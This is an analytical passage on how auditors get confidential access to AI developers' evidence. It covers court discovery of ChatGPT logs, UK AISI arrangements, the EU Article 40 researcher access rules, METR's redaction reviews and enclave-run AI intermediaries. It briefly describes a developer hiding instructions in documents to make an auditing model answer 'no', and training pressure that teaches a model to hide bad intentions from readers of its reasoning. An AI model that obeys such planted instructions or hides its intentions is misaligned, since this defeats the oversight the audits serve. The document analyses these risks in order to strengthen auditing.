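A proof can show that a stored reply is genuine and came from the audited model, but someone still has to decide what the conversation means. If a user writes that his neighbour is opening his post and the chatbot agrees, it may have endorsed a delusion or responded sensibly to a real crime. Where software cannot reliably tell the difference, a person has to read the raw record. The developer may not want the auditor to read it, and the auditor may not trust the developer to do so, so the job often goes to a trusted intermediary.

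### When a person has to read

Checking a classifier's labels usually requires the least reading. A few hundred flagged conversations may be enough, but two people should label them independently, and their raw agreement can mislead. Suppose each reader finds an endorsed delusion in 50 of 500 conversations, and they give the same label to 450. That is 90% agreement, but two readers who each picked 50 conversations at random would agree about 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

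$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Here the readers agree on only 25 endorsements, and each marked 25 more that the other rejected. They need a clearer definition of a delusion before anyone uses their labels to correct a count.

Investigating one person's death or breakdown requires the whole conversation. The investigator has to match messages with events in the person's life, and so needs names and dates that a researcher could do without. Reading a conversation of a million words at 250 words a minute would take about 67 hours.

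An auditor may suspect that a developer released an update despite evidence that it made the chatbot endorse more delusions. Conversations with the chatbot do not show what the developer knew, so the auditor needs internal test results and staff messages. If the developer blacks out names and dates, the auditor may be unable to tell who received a warning and when.

### The terms of access

The two sides can agree on conditions for letting someone read the raw evidence, and most of these conditions also limit what the reader can do.

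| Condition | What it offers | What it can cost the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Security clearance | Fewer careless or hostile readers | Long delays, and a small pool of people to choose from |
| Secure room | Nobody takes a copy away | Travel, missing software, and machines that the developer may control |
| Confidentiality agreement | A legal remedy if the reader talks | The freedom to publish |
| Payment by the developer | Money for skilled readers | A reason to avoid upsetting the client |
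| Power to compel | Evidence that the developer would prefer to withhold | Lawyers' fees and months or years of argument |

Giving vetted people a copy is risky. In February 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers its LLaMA model, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) cites this as an example of accidental exposure.

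A secure room prevents that kind of leak, but whoever runs the room can obstruct the auditors. The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and in 2024 a court had OpenAI set up a tightly controlled computer system where they could search its training data. In a later court filing, the organisations say they met nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week (News Plaintiffs, 2026). By their account, OpenAI refused to install some of their software and stopped searches that were running, and its engineers erased their programs and results from one machine. Even if all of this was accidental, a room run by a third party would have been better.

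Hurel and her co-authors wrote their report for a taskforce at RUSI, a British defence think tank. They held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and consulted 39 experts, including staff of AI companies, evaluators and cybersecurity specialists. They rated how much each kind of access to a model adds to risks such as theft, leaked passwords and accounts that stay open after an evaluation ends. They considered the ability to change a model's internals the most dangerous kind of access, and found that even ordinary querying carries some risk, because a competitor can train a copy on the answers.

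The taskforce makes three main recommendations. Developers and evaluators should adopt common terms for levels of access, and it suggests the AL1 to AL3 scale. They should agree on standards for granting, securing, monitoring and revoking access. They should also share information about security incidents and use it to revise the risk ratings, which so far rest largely on expert judgement. The controls the taskforce suggests include vetting evaluators, making credentials expire automatically and giving good-faith researchers legal protection.

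Most of this is sensible, but it mainly protects the developer. Google supported the project, government regulators were outside its scope, and Hurel and colleagues do not try to define how much access is enough. They do not rate access to users' conversations, so an auditor who wants to read chats would need a similar analysis of the risks to users.

The taskforce also recommends logging evaluators' sessions and having developers review patterns in their queries, but this could reveal test questions that auditors need to keep confidential. Logging only the number and timing of queries would reveal much less. If the developer also needs the text of the queries, a third party could hold it and open it only after a suspected breach.

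### A government institute

The UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI), renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, tests unreleased models by agreement with their developers. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the renaming, describes how it protects developers' secrets. Only staff named on a list for a particular role get access. The institute uses one code name for each main company and another for each test of an unreleased model.

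In return, AISI wants a version of the model without its usual safety training, the ability to switch safeguards off, and permission to train the model further. It also wants regular discussions with the developer's own testers and guarantees that the developer will not log AISI's questions. Before AISI receives a model, it writes down its methods and drafts the report's format, which makes it harder for anyone to change the test after seeing the results.

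AISI seems to have obtained fairly deep access this way. Its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI gave AISI non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Government testers can also use intelligence about national security threats that academics would not see. But the collaboration is voluntary, so a developer can end it. AISI also says the science is too new for its tests to certify that a system is safe.

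The institute's accounts concern access to models. Letting a government body read users' conversations would raise a different concern, because someone who told a chatbot about illegal drug use might reasonably fear that the police would find out. A government institute would need to be legally barred from passing records on, and users would have to trust that protection.

### A court

Courts can order a company to share evidence against its will. In the New York Times copyright case against OpenAI, the news organisations asked for 120 million ChatGPT conversations to check how often the chatbot had reproduced their articles, and the parties later agreed on a sample of 20 million. OpenAI then proposed to run its own search of the sample for conversations involving the plaintiffs' work. According to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, Magistrate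 Judge Ona Wang rejected this proposal and in November 2025 ordered the company to hand over all 20 million conversations in de-identified form.

OpenAI (2025) objected that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the claims about ChatGPT's outputs. If so, at most 2,000 were relevant. This strongly supports the privacy objection, but it is a weak reason to let OpenAI do the search, since a slightly too narrow search could miss most of the relevant conversations. In a later filing, OpenAI (2025) argued that disclosure on this scale broke the rule that evidence-gathering must be proportionate.

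District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the orders in January 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes his finding that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* reports that only the plaintiffs' lawyers and expert analysts may see the logs. Because these readers work for the plaintiffs, they have good reason to search hard for evidence against OpenAI, and OpenAI can challenge what they find.

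The dispute continued after the order. The plaintiffs say that OpenAI replaced about 10% of the selected conversations with others, partly because it had deleted the originals, and redacted the sample so heavily that the court called it "unusable". They also say the company had told the court that it could not readily search its logs. In April 2026, after the court had ordered a second round of questioning under oath, the plaintiffs learned from an OpenAI witness about a set of 78 million de-identified conversations. By then they had filed at least 14 motions and attended 11 hearings.

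In July, the plaintiffs asked the court to penalise OpenAI for hiding evidence (ABC News, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI called the accusations "blatantly false" (World IP Review, *NYT accuses OpenAI of lying and destroying evidence*). It has argued that the 78 million conversations were not a new source of data because they came from the same pool as the sample. It also says it spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on providing evidence (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'*, 2026). In early November, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide their claims without a trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

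An auditor should not treat the plaintiffs' account as established, but the dates are undisputed, and they show how slow compulsion can be. The plaintiffs first asked for output logs in May 2024 and got the order about 18 months later. A developer could replace its model several times in that period. Courts also allow questioning under oath, which few other intermediaries can offer and which is especially useful when the dispute is about what a company knew or was able to do.

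### Vetted researchers

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a way to obtain private data without a lawsuit. It applies to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. A chatbot is covered only if it is part of a designated service. The research must concern systemic risks, which include serious harm to people's mental well-being, so a study of delusions could qualify.

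Researchers apply to a national regulator. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data, and make their results public free of charge. If the regulator approves, it sends the company a request for the data. The company can ask for changes only if it does not have the data or if sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must then suggest an alternative, and the regulator decides.

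Researchers could first request private data on 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. Experience with a related rule on public data shows why enforcement matters. In February 2025, the non-profit Democracy Reporting International sued X in Berlin for data ahead of that month's German election. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. A fine may change how a company handles later requests, but it comes too late to help a study of a past election.

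An advantage of Article 40 for the delusion audit is that a regulator, rather than the developer, chooses who gets access. Its main weakness is that researchers must describe the data they want before seeing what exists, and a company that stores a useful label under an obscure name has little reason to mention it.

### Academics working with company staff

Insiders can help with that problem. In 2020, Meta, then called Facebook, invited academics to study how Facebook and Instagram affected the US presidential election. Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker led a team of 17 outside researchers, who designed the studies with Meta's staff. The staff handled the raw user data. Meta did not pay the academics, and they had the final say over what the papers concluded.

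The project also appointed an observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In *Science* in 2023, he judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but said it should not be a model for future collaborations, because the academics had "independence by permission". Meta's staff understood the company's data and systems far better than the outsiders, who could not ask about things they did not know existed.

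One of the project's studies was an experiment on Facebook's recommendation algorithm. Other researchers later attributed its results to changes the company made during the experiment. An outside team can allow for such changes only if someone tells them or they can detect the changes. The criticism also applies to Anthropic's pilot with Stanford, Oxford and METR, since Anthropic invited the groups and ran the tool.

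| | UK AISI | Court in the New York Times case | Article 40 | 2020 election study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of access | Agreement with the developer | Court order | Regulator's request, with possible fines | Meta's invitation |
| Who handles the confidential evidence | AISI staff | The plaintiffs' lawyers and experts | Vetted researchers | Meta staff |
| How the company can limit it | Refuse or withdraw | Object, appeal and delay | Ask for changes on two grounds | Choose whom to invite and what to tell them |
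| Best suited to | Dangerous abilities of unreleased models | Disputes about past conduct | Risks across a whole service | Experiments that need the company's help |

None of these is clearly best for every audit. I would not use a court to check 500 labels, or a voluntary arrangement to find out whether executives ignored a warning.

### What users agreed to

The ChatGPT users had no part in the decision to share their 20 million conversations. Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) complains that nobody asked or even notified them. In May 2025, the court had also ordered OpenAI to keep logs that it would otherwise have deleted, so the search for evidence meant the company had to store more private conversations.

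Sharing data without consent can be lawful. In the US case, the court's order was the legal basis, and a protective order limited who could read the logs. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, consent is one of six legal bases for using personal data, and others include a legal obligation and a task in the public interest. Conversations about delusions will often contain health data, which needs a further justification.

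Asking users for consent is better where practical, but those who agree may differ from those who refuse, and the relatives and colleagues they mention have not consented. A person in the middle of a delusion may not be able to make an informed choice. An auditor could ask again after the person has recovered and delete the record if they refuse.

De-identification reduces the harm from sharing, but it works badly on free text because the events described can identify someone. Software can delete a nurse's name and leave the account of her dispute with the only hospital on an island. The software can also miss names. Even if a reviewer checked 3,000 random conversations and found no missed identifiers, as many as 20,000 of 20 million conversations could still contain one.

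Stricter deletion also removes evidence. According to MediaPost, the publishers allege that OpenAI's redactions removed the addresses of their websites and articles, even though the case is about those articles. In a delusion audit, software might remove the name of a public figure who the chatbot said was sending the user messages. The auditor should have someone compare a few hundred conversations before and after redaction and report both how often private details were left in and how often evidence was removed.

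The risk also depends on who receives the records. Lawyers who spoke to Bloomberg Government thought re-identification was very unlikely in the OpenAI case, because the readers are lawyers and experts under a court order. These readers probably do have little reason to look for names. But a thief who copied the files from a law firm would be under no such order, so the intermediary's computer security matters as much as its trustworthiness.

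### An AI model as the intermediary

A human reader remembers what they have read, but an AI model can read a record and then lose all trace of it. In 2025 the computer scientist Ilia Shumailov and colleagues proposed using capable models as trusted third parties, provided that they keep no memory between tasks and that strict rules limit what they can release. For the delusion audit, this could work as follows:

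1. The developer and auditor agree on the model, its exact instructions, the questions and the permitted answers, and both sign the plan.
2. A secure enclave loads the model, and each side checks through attestation that the enclave is running the agreed software.
3. The developer sends encrypted conversations or internal documents to the enclave.
4. The model answers each question, and a simple program blocks anything except a permitted answer, such as "yes" or "no".
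5. The enclave releases the answers and shuts down, erasing the model's working memory and its copy of the records.

This resembles the classifiers that Google runs in enclaves, but a capable model could handle harder questions. It might read thousands of unredacted staff messages and report whether anyone warned, before a release, that the chatbot was endorsing more delusions. A yes-or-no answer can leak at most one bit of information, however much the model reads.

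Researchers have built an open-source prototype that carries out example plans from start to finish in a real enclave. The prototype shows that the parts work together, but not that a model can judge intent from a company's messages. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, still lists confidential analysis by AI models as a question for future research. It notes that current enclaves are generally unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes, so a weaker model may have to read the evidence.

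The developer supplies the documents, so it could hide instructions in them telling the model to answer "no". If the model's weights are public, the developer can test these instructions on its own copy until they work. A private model makes this harder, but one side has to trust whoever made it. Such a model could leak information through its mistakes, for example by raising a false alarm whenever it sees a particular trade secret.

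Using several models from different makers would help with both problems. Suppose each of five models misses a real case 10% of the time, and the enclave reports the majority answer. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three miss the same case is

$$10(0.1)^3(0.9)^2 + 5(0.1)^4(0.9) + (0.1)^5 \approx 0.9\%.$$

Models with similar training will share some mistakes, and one hidden instruction may fool several of them. Unusual disagreement between the models would be a warning sign. The auditor can also mix in documents with known answers to measure ordinary errors, but that test would not reveal an instruction hidden only in the developer's files.

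False accusations are easier to correct than missed cases, because a developer that receives a wrong "yes" can submit further evidence to the enclave and ask for a new answer. A public log should record every attempt, since a developer that tries 40 versions of its explanation is probably searching for one that gets a wrong "no" from the model. No developer will appeal against a wrong "no", so someone with clearance has to read a random sample of the records behind the "no" answers.

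Erasing the model also rules out a second round of questions, like the one the plaintiffs put to OpenAI's witness. The two sides can partly make up for this by keeping the signed plan and a commitment to the records. If the developer still has the records, another enclave can repeat the analysis, perhaps with a better model.

### What the public has to take on trust

Outsiders cannot judge an intermediary's competence from its conclusion. A report that "independent experts reviewed 500 conversations" could describe two psychiatrists whose ratings agreed closely (a kappa of 0.9) or one unqualified contractor. The intermediary can publish its reviewers' qualifications, how closely they agreed and how well they did on test transcripts without revealing any private record. If it publishes none of these, outsiders should give little weight to the label "independent".

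Independence is harder to measure. An intermediary that takes no money may still need the developer to grant it access for its next project, and people reading its findings cannot tell whether it softened one to keep that access. Guaranteed access for several years would help, as would letting a regulator choose the intermediary and pay it from a levy on all developers. People who review confidential evidence in a court case face a different pressure because their client wants to win, but everyone knows which side they are on.

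Questions that the intermediary was not allowed to ask are the easiest to hide. Court records reveal many of them because the parties argue over each request in public filings, although much of the key testimony in the News Plaintiffs' motion is redacted. Outside court, intermediaries could publish a cryptographic commitment to their full list of questions before negotiating with the developer, then reveal the list with the results so that readers can see which questions went unanswered.

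## Reporting a finding when the evidence cannot be published

Readers of an audit based on private conversations cannot check the evidence. They have only the auditor's description of the work, so it needs enough detail for them to see how the finding might be wrong.

### What the auditor should state

The table shows what this could look like for an invented audit of whether a chatbot encourages self-harm.

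| What to state | Example | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| The exact claim | "Encouraged" means that the chatbot approved of self-harm or described a method | A wider definition would also count replies that only failed to discourage it |
| Sampling frame | Conversations on consumer plans in May 2026; no business traffic | The finding may not hold for anything outside the frame |
| Access requested and refused | The developer supplied the counts but refused to share user complaints | Contrary evidence may be in what the developer refused |
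| Who wrote and ran the code | The auditor wrote the classifier's instructions; the developer ran them | The developer could have changed the result |
| Noise and suppression | Noise of about ±3 on the count; no minimum category size | The published count may differ from the real one |
| Redactions | The developer removed two passages about its safety filters; the estimate doesn't depend on them | The conclusion might rest on something readers cannot see |
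| Payment | No fee, but free use of the model | The auditor may want to keep the developer happy |
| Review rights | The developer could remove confidential details but could not block publication | A bad result might never have appeared |

Review rights need exact wording. A right to check a study's accuracy, which Anthropic had for the 2026 pilot studies, gives a developer more influence than a right to remove trade secrets.

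A statement about redactions can be short. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers four companies, states in its opening sentence that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. This tells readers whether they are missing anything important, although they have to trust METR's judgment.

### Rewriting "the model rarely encourages self-harm"

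Nobody could prove this claim wrong, because "rarely" could mean one conversation in 100 or one in a million. To replace it with a number, suppose the developer drew a random sample of 250,000 conversations from the consumer plans. A classifier flagged 400 of them, and a reader with clearance confirmed 50 as real cases. In a separate test, the classifier caught 160 of 200 transcripts known to contain the behaviour, so its sensitivity is about 80%. The estimated rate is

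$$\frac{50 / 0.8}{250{,}000} = \frac{62.5}{250{,}000} = 2.5 \text{ per } 10{,}000.$$

Chance affects both the sample and the sensitivity test, and the published count includes noise. Together, these uncertainties give a 95% range of about 1.9 to 3.3 per 10,000.

The denominator also matters. Suppose that users mentioned self-harm in 2,500 of the sampled conversations, and that all the cases were among these. The chatbot then encouraged self-harm in 2.5% of the conversations where the subject came up. The auditor could write:

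> In May 2026, the chatbot encouraged self-harm in about 2.5 of every 10,000 conversations on its consumer plans (95% range: 1.9 to 3.3). When users had mentioned self-harm, it did so in about one conversation in 40. These figures exclude business customers, who account for 40% of all conversations.

If the consumer plans had 100 million conversations that month, the estimate would amount to 25,000 cases. Given that number, readers could disagree with a press officer who called such cases rare.

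The last sentence of the rewritten claim matters because business customers include companies that build companion apps. If $b$ is the unknown rate in business traffic, the rate per 10,000 conversations across the whole service is

$$0.6 \times 2.5 + 0.4 \times b.$$

The overall rate would be 1.5 if business customers' users never encountered the problem, and 11.5 if they encountered it ten times as often as consumers. The auditor can therefore say something useful only about the consumer plans, not about the model in general.

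Suppressing small categories would change the claim differently, by leaving the total number of cases uncertain. Suppose the developer sorted the confirmed cases by type and left out eight categories because each had fewer than 20 cases. The 50 published cases would be a minimum, and the missing categories could contain up to $8 \times 19 = 152$ more. After correction for the classifier's sensitivity, the rate could be as high as 10.1 per 10,000, before allowing for sampling error. The auditor would have to write "at least 2.5 and possibly as many as 10". Combining the small categories into an "other" category would avoid most of this uncertainty.

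METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) corrected a claim about a staff survey. Anthropic had asked 16 of its staff whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. It reported that none believed the model met this threshold. But five had at first given answers other than "unlikely", and one of the five never directly answered, even when Anthropic followed up. METR's more accurate version was that one person had not directly answered and the other fifteen, after follow-up, had put the chance below 50%. "Below 50%" was the lowest answer the survey allowed, so someone who thought the chance was 45% would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was zero.

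### What METR saw behind the redactions

The 2025 review that began this series is a useful test of how much an outside reader can add. Anthropic had argued in a report that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted versions of the report, an internal team's draft criticism of it, samples of test data, and answers to a checklist of assumptions.

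METR asked what the redactions covered, whether Anthropic's public reasons for them were sound, whether they struck a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether any of them affected METR's disagreements with the report. The redactions covered details such as how Anthropic trained its models and filtered their training data. METR found them reasonable, because publishing the details would have helped competitors and done little or nothing for safety. It also confirmed that the public version marked every cut, so readers knew where text was missing.

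The access led to a correction. Anthropic had first told METR that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide bad intentions from anyone who reads that reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised the report.

Readers still had to take much on trust. The redactions that mattered most to METR's judgement concerned how much more capable Opus 4 was than its predecessor, and whether Opus 4.1 was similar enough to Opus 4 for the same conclusion to apply. On METR's advice, Anthropic added to the public report that it had shared an estimate of the increase in effective computing power, but readers did not see the estimate, and METR could not directly verify it. The checklist answers also stayed private. METR had wanted to compare them with what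 employees believed, but had interviewed only one employee before publishing.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which dealt with Opus 4.6, examined five redactions. The reviewers thought all five were defensible, but that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside, and that the label "public safety" on another should have mentioned operational security too. They did not assess whether facts Anthropic had shared only in private messages belonged in the report, and readers can't learn of such omissions from redaction marks. One of these facts was that an automatic scan for training tasks that might encourage power-seeking had failed on 4% of the tasks.

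The redactions were much more of a problem in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent over eleven weeks on the work, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and held about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers speed up. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

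In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that METR thought readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, who oversees Anthropic's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary.

Brinsa also compares what Anthropic wrote in public and in private. In August, Anthropic stated in the public version of its risk report that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was consistent with the private estimate but did not show how close that estimate was to two.

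News coverage can also drop a finding's qualifications. AP (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but omitted that the finding was restricted to well-specified tasks. An auditor should therefore put the most important limit in the same sentence as the number, where a journalist is less likely to drop it.

### What the law requires in December 2026

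No law yet in force in California, New York or Illinois requires an independent audit of an AI developer. The four main sets of rules differ most in who can see the unredacted evidence.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Mostly starts on 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | In use since August 2025, by companies that sign it |
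| Redactions in public documents | Allowed for trade secrets, security, public safety or legal reasons, with an explanation | Broadly similar to California's | Broadly similar to California's | Public summaries may omit sensitive details |
| Who has the full version | The developer, for five years | The developer | The developer, for five years, and the auditor | The developer and the EU's AI Office |
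| Outside checks | The developer describes how it uses outside assessors | No compulsory audit | Annual independent audit | Outside evaluators test the model, with exceptions |

SB 53 requires a developer that redacts a document to describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information. METR goes further in its reviews by reporting whether someone independent agreed with the developer's reasons for redacting.

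The EU code is voluntary, but signing it is a recognised way to show compliance with the AI Act. The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and under its timetable the European Commission could fine their developers from August 2026. Signatories give the AI Office unredacted reports on models with systemic risk, but need to publish a summary only if it would help to assess or reduce the risk. They don't need an outside evaluator if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they have searched for a qualified evaluator and not found one.

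Illinois will be stricter than California and New York. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that campaigners had wanted compulsory audits in the California and New York laws too, but that neither law requires them. In Illinois, the audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

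Illinois's AI safety law requires a developer to give its auditor the unredacted versions of its published documents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have technical expertise in AI safety. According to the technology supplier Carahsoft, they must also have no financial interest in the developer, and a summary and redacted report must be published within 30 days and sent to the state's attorney general and emergency agency. A developer that breaks the law can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

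These audits will mainly test whether a company complies with its own safety framework. DLA Piper (2026) says the auditor must describe the developer's compliance, "or lack thereof", with the law's section on these frameworks. A company with an undemanding framework could pass easily. The state laws also concern catastrophes such as attacks with weapons of mass destruction, so they would not require an audit of whether a chatbot encourages self-harm. The EU code could cover that question, since it includes public health among the risks companies should consider, but it leaves them a lot of discretion. For now, an auditor studying self-harm has to get most of the disclosures in the first table by contract.

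### Assurance levels and standards for evaluators

Readers also need to know how thoroughly an auditor investigated. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by AVERI founder Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* summarises.

| Level | Time | Access |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks | Limited private information |
| AAL-2 | Months | More internal information, including staff interviews |
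| AAL-3 | Years | Nearly all internal information |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, over years | All internal information, with the aim of detecting deception |

The January 2026 proposal urged leading developers to get AAL-1 audits immediately and AAL-2 audits within a year. An AAL-2 audit should be able to find negligence, cherry-picked results, and gaps between a company's policies and its conduct.

METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic would probably come closest to AAL-2. Two weeks earlier, METR had published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which looks more like AAL-1 because Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Without a label of this kind, a reader might give the two equal weight.

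But the levels describe what the auditor saw, and readers of the more thorough assessment saw little of its best evidence. A high level also doesn't make the measurements valid, since an auditor could spend years inside a company and still use a classifier that misses half the cases.

Standards for evaluators are mostly voluntary. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out what a network of nine governments and the EU agree on. Evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they begin, report each test separately, state their uncertainty, and explain their methods so that others can repeat the work. The members had not settled how flexible a reporting template should be or what evaluators should withhold. Outsiders cannot exactly repeat an audit of private conversations, but the auditor can at least publish the code and mock data so that others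 can check the method for mistakes.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR relies on donations and promises to disclose any conflict of interest it cannot remove, although AI companies give it free use of their models. In Illinois, the developer will hire the auditor. An appendix to *Frontier AI Auditing* covers the risks of such "auditee pays" arrangements and the alternatives.

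### Credibility without accountability

Critics can object that a confidential audit gives a company the credibility of outside scrutiny while leaving the public unable to judge either the company or the auditor. Cotra (2026), who works with the evaluator METR, argues much of this in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. If evaluators publish only a general verdict, she argues, outsiders cannot tell a careful investigation from a poor one, and companies can get away with choosing friendly evaluators. She wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that readers have to trust their honesty but not their judgement on difficult scientific questions.

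I think the objection is right about verdicts without evidence, but it does not show that confidential audits are worthless. METR's private access led Anthropic to correct its account of the training pressure, and METR found the error in the survey claim by asking about answers the public had not seen. Readers benefited from both corrections, but they could not learn how many other errors remained. Several arrangements could help with that.

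An auditor who cannot publish the evidence can ask a second reviewer to examine it without knowing the auditor's conclusion. If each has a 30% chance of missing a serious flaw, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that both miss it is 9%. In practice they will tend to miss some of the same flaws, especially if the developer chose them both. A second reviewer cannot notice a document that the developer hid from everyone, so this is a better check on the auditor's judgement than on the developer's honesty.

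Another option is to seal the evidence for later inspection. The auditor would deposit an encrypted copy with a third party and publish a cryptographic commitment to it. The contract would set the conditions for opening it, such as a court order, a serious incident or a fixed date. This suits trade secrets, because details of how a company trained a model in 2026 will probably be worth little to competitors in 2030. It suits private conversations much less well, because someone's suicidal thoughts stay sensitive. For the self-harm audit, it would be better to seal the code, the labels and the hashes of the conversations, and to keep the text only if the users agreed. The state laws' five-year rule is a weaker form of sealing, because the developer keeps the file.

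The auditor's right to publish disagreement seems the most important of these protections, and the evidence on it is fairly encouraging. In the review that corrected the survey claim, METR wrote that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion, although it agreed with the conclusion for other reasons. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR has also published some reviews in two versions, from before and after Anthropic revised its report, so readers can see which criticisms led to changes.

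However, Anthropic had the right to veto publication of several of these reviews. It allowed METR's reviews of Opus 4.6 to be published, but a right of veto makes the whole published record harder to interpret. If a developer blocks only the most critical reviews, it will look safer than it is even if every published review is honest. METR reduced this risk by getting permission to say publicly that a review was under way, so that people would notice if it never appeared. It also said it wanted future contracts to let the developer redact reviews but not block them.

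Even then, a developer could redact the reasons for a disagreement until the disagreement was hard to understand. The November terms offered some protection, because METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. An auditor should insist on at least that much, and on the right to publish its overall conclusion in its own words. If the developer will not agree, the auditor can still advise it privately, but neither should call the result an independent audit.
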